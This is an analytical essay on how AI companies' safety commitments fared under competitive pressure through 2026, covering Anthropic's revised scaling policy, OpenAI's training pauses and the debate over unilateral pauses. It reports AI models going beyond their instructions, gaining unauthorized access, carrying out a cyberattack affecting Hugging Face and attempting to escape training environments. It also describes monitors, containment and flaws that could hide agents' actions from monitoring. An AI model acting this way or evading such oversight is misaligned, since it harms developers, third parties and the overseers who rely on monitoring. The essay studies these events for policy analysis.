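The weakness was that Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and could revise all of them. Until October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, an early sign of danger, automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic then revised the policy so that this ability triggered only further tests and faster preparation of those safeguards, because it had decided that the capability at that level did not need them. The company also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument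 that a model was far enough from each threshold, saying that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. These technical reasons were sensible, but the changes made it harder for an outsider to tell when the company had to pause.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Even the 2023 policy had a narrow exception for competition. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By 2025 the exception covered ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because this would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

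OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, including from people who had campaigned for the 2023 letter. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also made its adoption of safeguards depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

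These clauses follow the same logic as the two-player example, where joining a race that is already dangerous makes it only slightly worse. They can be reasonable for each company and still produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. If the third releases a dangerous model, the other two may each lower their safeguards to just above 3 and truthfully report that they are still more careful than the third, so the least careful developer roughly sets the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's third condition could prevent this if the company applied it strictly, because two companies that drop from 8 or 9 to 4 probably do increase the overall risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

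Such an exception also changes what rivals expect. Under the 2023 promise, a careless competitor could hope that Anthropic would fall behind, but it could not blame Anthropic for its own decision to rush. Once every company reserves the right to respond to the others, each can cite the others' policies as a reason to expect a race.

### Less time for tests

Competition can weaken a promise even if its wording stays the same, if companies spend less time on the tests that decide whether it applies. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. A member of the testing team admitted that the schedule was tight but said a week was enough. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, whereas testers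 of GPT-4 had had about six months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The Decoder, a German technology publication, noted that OpenAI published its new framework, with the clause about rivals, shortly after these reports.

The newspapers relied mainly on unnamed sources, but they had several, and OpenAI disputed the importance of the shorter schedule more than its existence. METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI models can do, also said on the record that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Some tests at OpenAI therefore likely became shorter between 2023 and 2025.

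It is harder to tell whether the tests became worse. A computer can now run in an afternoon tests that took people weeks in 2023, and six months may have been unusually long because the company had few tests ready and no close competitor. But some dangers take time to find because testers have to work out how to provoke them, and automation helps less with that. The evidence for a link with competition also comes mostly from what insiders told reporters. No company has published when it began and finished testing each model, so outsiders cannot compare testing schedules with rivals' launches.

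Anthropic made a less dramatic change in October 2024, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to extend the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of other improvements. Fewer and better tests could be an improvement, so the change is weak evidence of cutting corners. It does show that a small safety staff has to choose between testing often and testing thoroughly when models change every few months.

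### Anthropic drops the unilateral promise

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

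The company blamed a collective action problem, in which people who each act sensibly get a result that none of them wants. It argued that the danger from AI depends on all developers together, so if a careful one paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the newest models and to influence what happened next. This is almost word for word the race argument that the company had promised for more than two years to act against.

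The change matters more for some kinds of model than for others. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and expects to meet the industry standard whatever others do. Its promise is weakest for the models it worries about most, those that could automate AI research and so start recursive self-improvement. Its working definition of these is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic thinks that, at that point, developers should be able to show that even the most capable states could not steal a model or use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. It promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and public reports, but does not guarantee that it will reach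 this standard.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay such a model. The table compares those rules with the earlier policy, for a case in which the safeguards are not ready:

| Situation | Policy in 2025 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own are at least as good |
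| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, but may lower the requirements if the rival endangers the world | No promise to delay |

The first row resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which slows down for safety only as much as its lead allows. The second is a conditional pause. Anthropic is likely to be in the third most of the time. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The second row also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

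In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic offered more disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to persuade governments to regulate. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its independence is limited because the seven founders, acting with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

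There is a decent case for the revision. A promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and it misleads governments that might otherwise write a law. A single company may also be unable to meet some of the highest standards. Anthropic points out that developers who all accept a credible set of rules would no longer need to guard against theft from each other, so strong safeguards would be less demanding in a joint arrangement than alone. The case would be stronger if Anthropic had kept the old promise until it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. Anthropic says the situation in which it would pause while reckless rivals went ahead "has not yet arisen". Expecting to be overtaken was enough to make it end the commitment, as the race argument predicts, but no one learned whether a pause would have been as damaging as the company feared.

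Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026 and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in the last one.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics disagreed about what Anthropic had given up. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She already had a low opinion of the original policy because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the ordinary errors and misuse of current chatbots. Others had admired the policy and felt betrayed. Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. A second Fortune (2026) article reported his view that people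 at Anthropic know how dangerous the work is but are still "locked in a race" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. This is one person's account of his colleagues' motives, but it fits the reasons Anthropic gave in February and the models in which a player who thinks itself more careful than its rival has an extra motive to hurry.

The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety and announced in its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'*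 (Constantin, 2026) set out the organisers' specific charges that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The charge about the pledges is largely right, since Anthropic did weaken the most important one. The word "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy, explained the change in its introduction and listed the differences from earlier versions. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the founders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Some signers have founded AI companies. People with such different aims could agree that Anthropic's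 conduct does not match its image, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should do instead, and the statement contains no call for a pause. The statement also does not establish that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. The signers single it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

Amodei in effect replied at the stock exchange the next day. In remarks reported by NPR, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this goes further than the company's written policy, which makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind. But Amodei did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, all of which Favaro and Clark wanted any credible pause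 to specify.

Going public put Anthropic's promise under new pressure. The company raised $81.3 billion in the share sale, and its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company made safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to push back.

An early test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose by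 about 7% when the market opened, but this is weak evidence that investors would tolerate a longer pause. It was only one morning's trading, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating all weekend.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay shows a company can hold back without a binding promise and without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic set the higher standard that the delay is meant to satisfy, and will itself decide in January whether it has met that standard.

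## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models without waiting for a rival to do the same. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models went beyond their instructions or gained access they were not supposed to have. The most serious incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). If the race argument is right, a company that pauses alone will fall behind its rivals, and OpenAI's two pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of that prediction.

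### What stopped, and when

OpenAI's first pause began before 18 August, the announcement date often given as its start. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company halted some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident, which it had disclosed on 21 July. It stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and later let them restart case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well as a model practises tasks by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did not date those two weeks, but they were over by 18 August and probably began in July, because Axios reported on 30 July that Altman had already spoken of having to pause training. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training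 of latest models* (2026) also puts the first halt in July.

OpenAI soon had another reason to slow down. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. At least part of the slowdown therefore fulfilled a written commitment. OpenAI did not invoke the clause that lets it relax its requirements when a rival is careless.

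Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described the paused work as a specific part of high-risk training and testing. But OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, which delayed that project by more than two weeks. OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended, and set no date for going ahead. By 11 September it had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

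The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that internal use of the models resumed along with training, which implies that OpenAI had paused that too. The company announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. It kept selling its products and held its annual conference for software developers on 29 September.

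The day before the conference, OpenAI also delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

| | First pause | Second pause |
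|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two weeks, probably from late July, over by 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; some other high-risk work for longer | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | Products and the developer conference |
| Condition for resuming | Stricter security for each type of work; more evidence of good behaviour for the largest run | Confidence in additional safeguards |
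| What changed | More monitoring and stronger isolation | Training without internet access and constant attempts to break the containment |

### Who decides when a pause is over

OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. Outsiders could not check either its confidence or the safeguards. On 20 July, OpenAI had disclosed a still earlier pause, in which it stopped staff from using a model built for long tasks, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, made the same complaint about that case, objecting that OpenAI had no formal standard for deciding that the monitoring was good enough.

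Leaving the length of a pause open has some merit. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which a fixed delay might not provide. But someone still has to define the standards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says the company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these documents three days before it resumed training.

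The pauses did produce better controls. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying behavior. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work, so a model could in principle keep running for an hour after the flag. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without internet access. An automatic system would stop a job if a model reached the internet anyway, and a central control could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

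During the second pause, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents look for ways to escape their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. They also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the work also benefited people outside OpenAI.

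It is unclear whether either pause was long enough. The improvements OpenAI announced in August did not prevent another incident in September. In October METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

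### Anthropic stops some training too

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not publicly race ahead in response. On 14 August, it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused some training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built an automatic monitor to block attempts to escape from these environments. The company had to design the monitor carefully because a model trained under it might learn to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement,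 but some environments were still awaiting human review or a better version of the monitor.

Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave security work to researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria", which is a more definite condition than a promise to resume when confident.

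Anthropic was probably not copying OpenAI. It had disclosed incidents of its own in late July, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, dates the first staff transfers to April. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution slows its competitors down, but here similar events had frightened both companies at about the same time. Nolan suggests that the two companies also seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave. If looking careful gains a company customers or staff, it has some reason to pause that the simple race models leave out.

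At the start of September, Anthropic was only the second leading lab to reveal a pause. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not announced one. None of this proves that rivals held back, because companies do not publish their training schedules and an ambitious new run takes time to prepare. Rivals also had little opportunity to exploit OpenAI's pauses. Apart from Altman's remarks in July, they heard nothing about the first pause until its two weeks were over, and they learned of the second only six days before training resumed.

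OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. The delay did no obvious harm, since nobody had promised to wait for OpenAI. But a competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on its public statements, would have stayed paused for more than three weeks while OpenAI trained. A conditional pause would have to require notice of the restart as well as the stop.

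### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not publish a total cost. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, though the estimate leaves out staff time and the value of the delayed research.

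The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, so every 1,000 chips running models need another 200 to monitor them. A company with a fixed supply of chips would therefore get about 17% less work out of them. If OpenAI monitored all its computing this way, it would lose the equivalent of two months a year, more than twice the length of both pauses combined. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way, and the computing power needed varies a lot between tasks. The loss also continues for as long as the monitoring does, while a careless rival that skips the monitoring avoids it.

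There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining the company's computing capacity so badly that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers use models that have already been trained. A halt in training gives them a reason to leave only if the next model comes late or is worse than a competitor's.

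OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the list of announcements on its *Safety* page dates another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to 5 November, five weeks after the second pause ended. The release of this model for cybersecurity work is only weak evidence about OpenAI's technical position. The company may have done much of the work before the pause, and a release date does not show how a model compares with a competitor's or how much sooner it could have been ready.

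Another part of the race argument is that researchers will leave a company that falls behind. Several senior people did leave OpenAI around the time of the first pause, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. He may be wrong about their motives, but a company where many employees are worried about the technology can also lose staff by refusing to slow down.

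Investors' reactions to the pauses are harder to judge, because OpenAI has no public share price that could show how they responded to each announcement. Anthropic went public in November, while OpenAI decided not to in 2026. This difference should not be attributed to pausing, since Anthropic had also paused some training.

### Why a year would be different

The pauses are evidence against the claim that no lab can stop on its own, even briefly, without serious harm to its competitive position. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for a total of 25 days without any obvious loss of customers, and was soon releasing new models again. If OpenAI had a three-month lead and its rivals kept up their pace, 25 days would use up a little more than a quarter of that lead, but a year-long pause would leave it nine months behind, or more if recursive self-improvement had begun.

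OpenAI was also in an unusually good position to pause. It was among the leaders, and during the first pause it had a very capable model nearly ready to sell. A company in fourth place with an ageing product might lose customers much sooner and would find it harder to raise the money to catch up. OpenAI's closest rival had also halted part of its training that summer.

Self-interest matters even more, because a model that escapes its test environment can damage its developer's systems, expose the developer to lawsuits and frighten its customers. OpenAI therefore had reason to repair its security whatever its competitors did, much as Nixon had reason to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviets did. The race argument mainly concerns cases where a company would bear most of the losses from stopping while everyone shared the benefit. A company would be in that position if it had secured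 its own systems but still feared what its next model might do to the world. Neither of OpenAI's pauses tested what a company would do in that case.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by each company. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are safe. If verification proves difficult, a company that sticks to its own conditions might have to stay paused for much longer than 11 days, unable to tell investors when it would resume.

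## The dispute over whether one company should stop alone

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company had its own security reasons for them. In the autumn of 2026, people who write about AI safety argued over the harder question of whether a leading company that fears its next model should stop building more capable AI even if no one else does. The argument began with *Against SURA*, a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is widely read by people worried about AI. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

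### Alexander's case

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the three demands that Alexander rejects. The first is that companies that take the danger of AI seriously should stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. The second is that employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. The third is that a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever China does. Alexander thinks people who make these demands have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

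He does support a pause, and his first choice, which he calls Plan A, is one that companies and governments all agree to. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the rules this would need, which would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. An earlier dialogue on the blog, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, makes fun of opponents who hear a proposal for a mutual pause with China and answer as if it were unilateral.

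Plan C is the fallback if no global pause happens. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the most safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

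Alexander thinks Plan A is the best option but will probably fail, which leaves much of the hope for a good outcome with Plan C. Plan A needs an alarmed public, well-informed politicians and verification technology, while Plan C needs leading companies whose managers and staff take the danger seriously. If those companies stop and those people quit, Plan C is left to people who worry less. Alexander also thinks SURA would make even Plan A less likely.

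Whether a careful company should stop alone depends on how much that would raise the chance of a global pause, and on how likely things are to end well without one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending well. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 60% if careful companies are in front and 40% if they have stopped. If they stay in the race, the overall chance of a good outcome is 66%. Stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to 52% to do as well. But someone who thinks alignment is very hard might lower the 60% and 40% to 10% and 5%. Stopping is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a global pause to 25%.

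People who disagree about SURA may therefore agree about politics but disagree about alignment. Alexander accepts that SURA could make sense to someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a global pause. He also lists other beliefs that would support SURA, such as the belief that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help the campaign for a pause.

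### What the fallback takes for granted

Plan C works only if the careful companies have a real lead, use it to improve safety, and are in fact more careful than the companies behind them.

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that no single company could spend long on safety before another caught up. The two leading companies might have more time if they paused together, because they would have until the third caught up. But if they did not trust each other, each would have only its lead over the other. Plan C therefore contains a smaller version of the coordination problem it is meant to avoid.

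Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that has published its own version of Plan A, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the entire American lead over China. A defender of Plan C could answer that a few months of slowdown are better than none, especially if AI models do most of the safety research by then. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way nebulous.

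A company also can't easily know when its lead will run out. If it thinks its nearest rival is between two and six months behind, it has to release its system after two months to be sure of being first, and may lose four months it could have spent on safety. Commercial pressure would shorten the delay further. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Under Plan C, a company in that position would hold back the most valuable product it had ever made. In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay only while it has a clear lead.

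There is modest evidence that the leaders are more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026, and by early September none of their main American rivals had announced a pause. However, both companies also had serious incidents to respond to. The case would be stronger if people inside a company were good judges of how careful it is compared with its rivals. In Tan's model, a player that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry, whether or not it is right.

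### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that announces it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff who did that work to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If other developers do not pause as a result, it starts training again.

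The company would define its own pause. It knows its teams and projects, so it can say which ones have stopped much more easily than an international agreement could define a pause for everyone. It would then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition over time. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent mistakes a mutual pause for a unilateral one. Irving complains that Alexander mistakes a limited unilateral pause for a permanent one, and says Alexander admits this deep in his post.

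A limited pause would reduce the chance of a good outcome without a global pause by less than stopping for good would. In the example above, if a limited pause lowered that chance from 60% to 55%, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 31% to break even, compared with 52% for stopping for good. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why an argument against stopping for good may be weak against stopping for two months.

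The company would also still have something to sell. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving said that people had barely begun to learn how to use existing models and would still be getting better at it after ten years without new ones. This is a stronger reassurance if every company pauses than if only one does, because a company that paused alone would soon have to sell an old model against newer ones. For a few months, though, the pause might partly pay for itself, because chips that are not training a new model can often serve customers, and in September OpenAI had more demand for GPT-6 Astra than it could serve.

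Irving also disputes the idea that companies are more willing to promise to pause if others do than to pause unconditionally. A conditional promise lets a company carry on for now, but it commits the company to a drastic step based on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react. Irving says companies tend not to act on such evidence. Anthropic's conditional promise illustrates the problem because it depends on evidence about rivals that the company expects not to have.

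A company that begins a limited pause still has to judge whether its rivals have followed. It stays stopped until it concludes that they are still training, whereas a company that has only made a conditional promise to stop keeps training while it is unsure. Investors would no doubt encourage the paused company to reach that conclusion quickly, so it would help to publish in advance the date of the decision and the test it will use.

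Lifland wants a similar pause for a whole country. He thinks the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Alexander both want an international agreement, but Lifland expects that stopping first would help secure one.

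### Is the fallback just racing?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone has a duty to stop unless they have "a damn good reason" not to. He does not usually judge actions by such rules, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. His argument mainly shifts the burden of proof. Alexander talks as if people who want a company to stop must show that stopping would work, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the company must justify continuing.

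He agrees with Alexander more than his title suggests. He accepts that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in Plan C. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both, but he doesn't think each person or group has to, since some can campaign for a halt while others work on alignment. He expects, but is not certain, that most reasonable versions of SURA would help both plans. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, started with different views on how to divide money and effort between the two, and found that their positions had converged a good deal by the end of the exchange.

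The obvious reason for a company to continue is that someone worse will otherwise build the system. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, objects that anyone can give this reason. He compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to win the race. He finds Alexander's tone far more thoughtful, but says that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, as he sees it, the good side accelerates to do something good with its power before the bad side arrives.

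Buterin bases his case on Alexander's own essay *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons*. The essay distinguishes asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Building AI faster is a symmetric weapon, because it works just as well for a Chinese laboratory that considers itself the responsible one, or for a reckless company that thinks highly of itself. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C fails this test because everyone who adopted it would race.

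He is right about the years before the critical point, when a company following Plan C would do the same things as one trying to win. They differ only in what they intend to do with the lead, which rivals cannot observe. Plan C therefore depends on a promise, much like the company promises of 2023, and gives rivals the same reasons to hurry as an ordinary race. But the plans could still end very differently. If the leader really did stop for three months to check that its system was safe, those months might matter more than anything else it had done.

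*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, and he accepts that those companies might fail to agree. But he rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, the next step is to press the better side to surrender. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like everyone to give up nuclear weapons, but does not think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He says the same about voting for the Democrats and staying on Twitter.

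Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens arm themselves to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it had dealt with the cartels, should reward these citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding.

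The two sets of analogies differ on whether the better side's actions endanger everyone. Ukraine's army does not risk destroying Ukraine each time it grows, whereas a careful company's superintelligence might kill the people it was built to protect. Pace's comparisons are closer to the AI case on this point. But his Mexican story has a government strong enough to arrest both militias, and Alexander needs a fallback only because no such authority exists between states. The story fits better within one country, since the American government could stop all its companies together.

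### Handing the lead to riskier firms

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, makes the most direct case for keeping the lead. His *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and the fiercer competition would push everyone towards riskier strategies. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a smaller lead allows less caution. A struggling company might skip a precaution like OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power. Mechanize, a start-up that supplies AI labs with training environments, sponsored Decker's post; he says his views are independent of it.

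Decker also thinks it is too early to pause. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, because it lacks the robots to survive without people and because each new model takes far more computing power than the last, which rules out a sudden leap. He recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, a decision that now looks silly. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, but says it might take ten or twenty.

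If Decker is right about the timing, a company that pauses now uses up its lead before the danger arrives. But a company that waits three years to pause may no longer have a lead, because rivals copy methods, hire away staff and buy more chips. Waiting is also risky if recursive self-improvement begins sooner than Decker expects, because the company would then lose the most by pausing just when a pause was most needed.

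His last objection is that nobody will ever know that alignment has been solved, because people will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems and cannot prove that the checkers are honest. A pause that lasts until alignment is certain would therefore never end. This is a good argument against making certainty the condition for resuming, but in Irving's pause the company resumes if nobody else has stopped. The objection would matter again if the pause succeeded and several companies stopped, because they would need to agree on how much evidence of safety was enough to resume.

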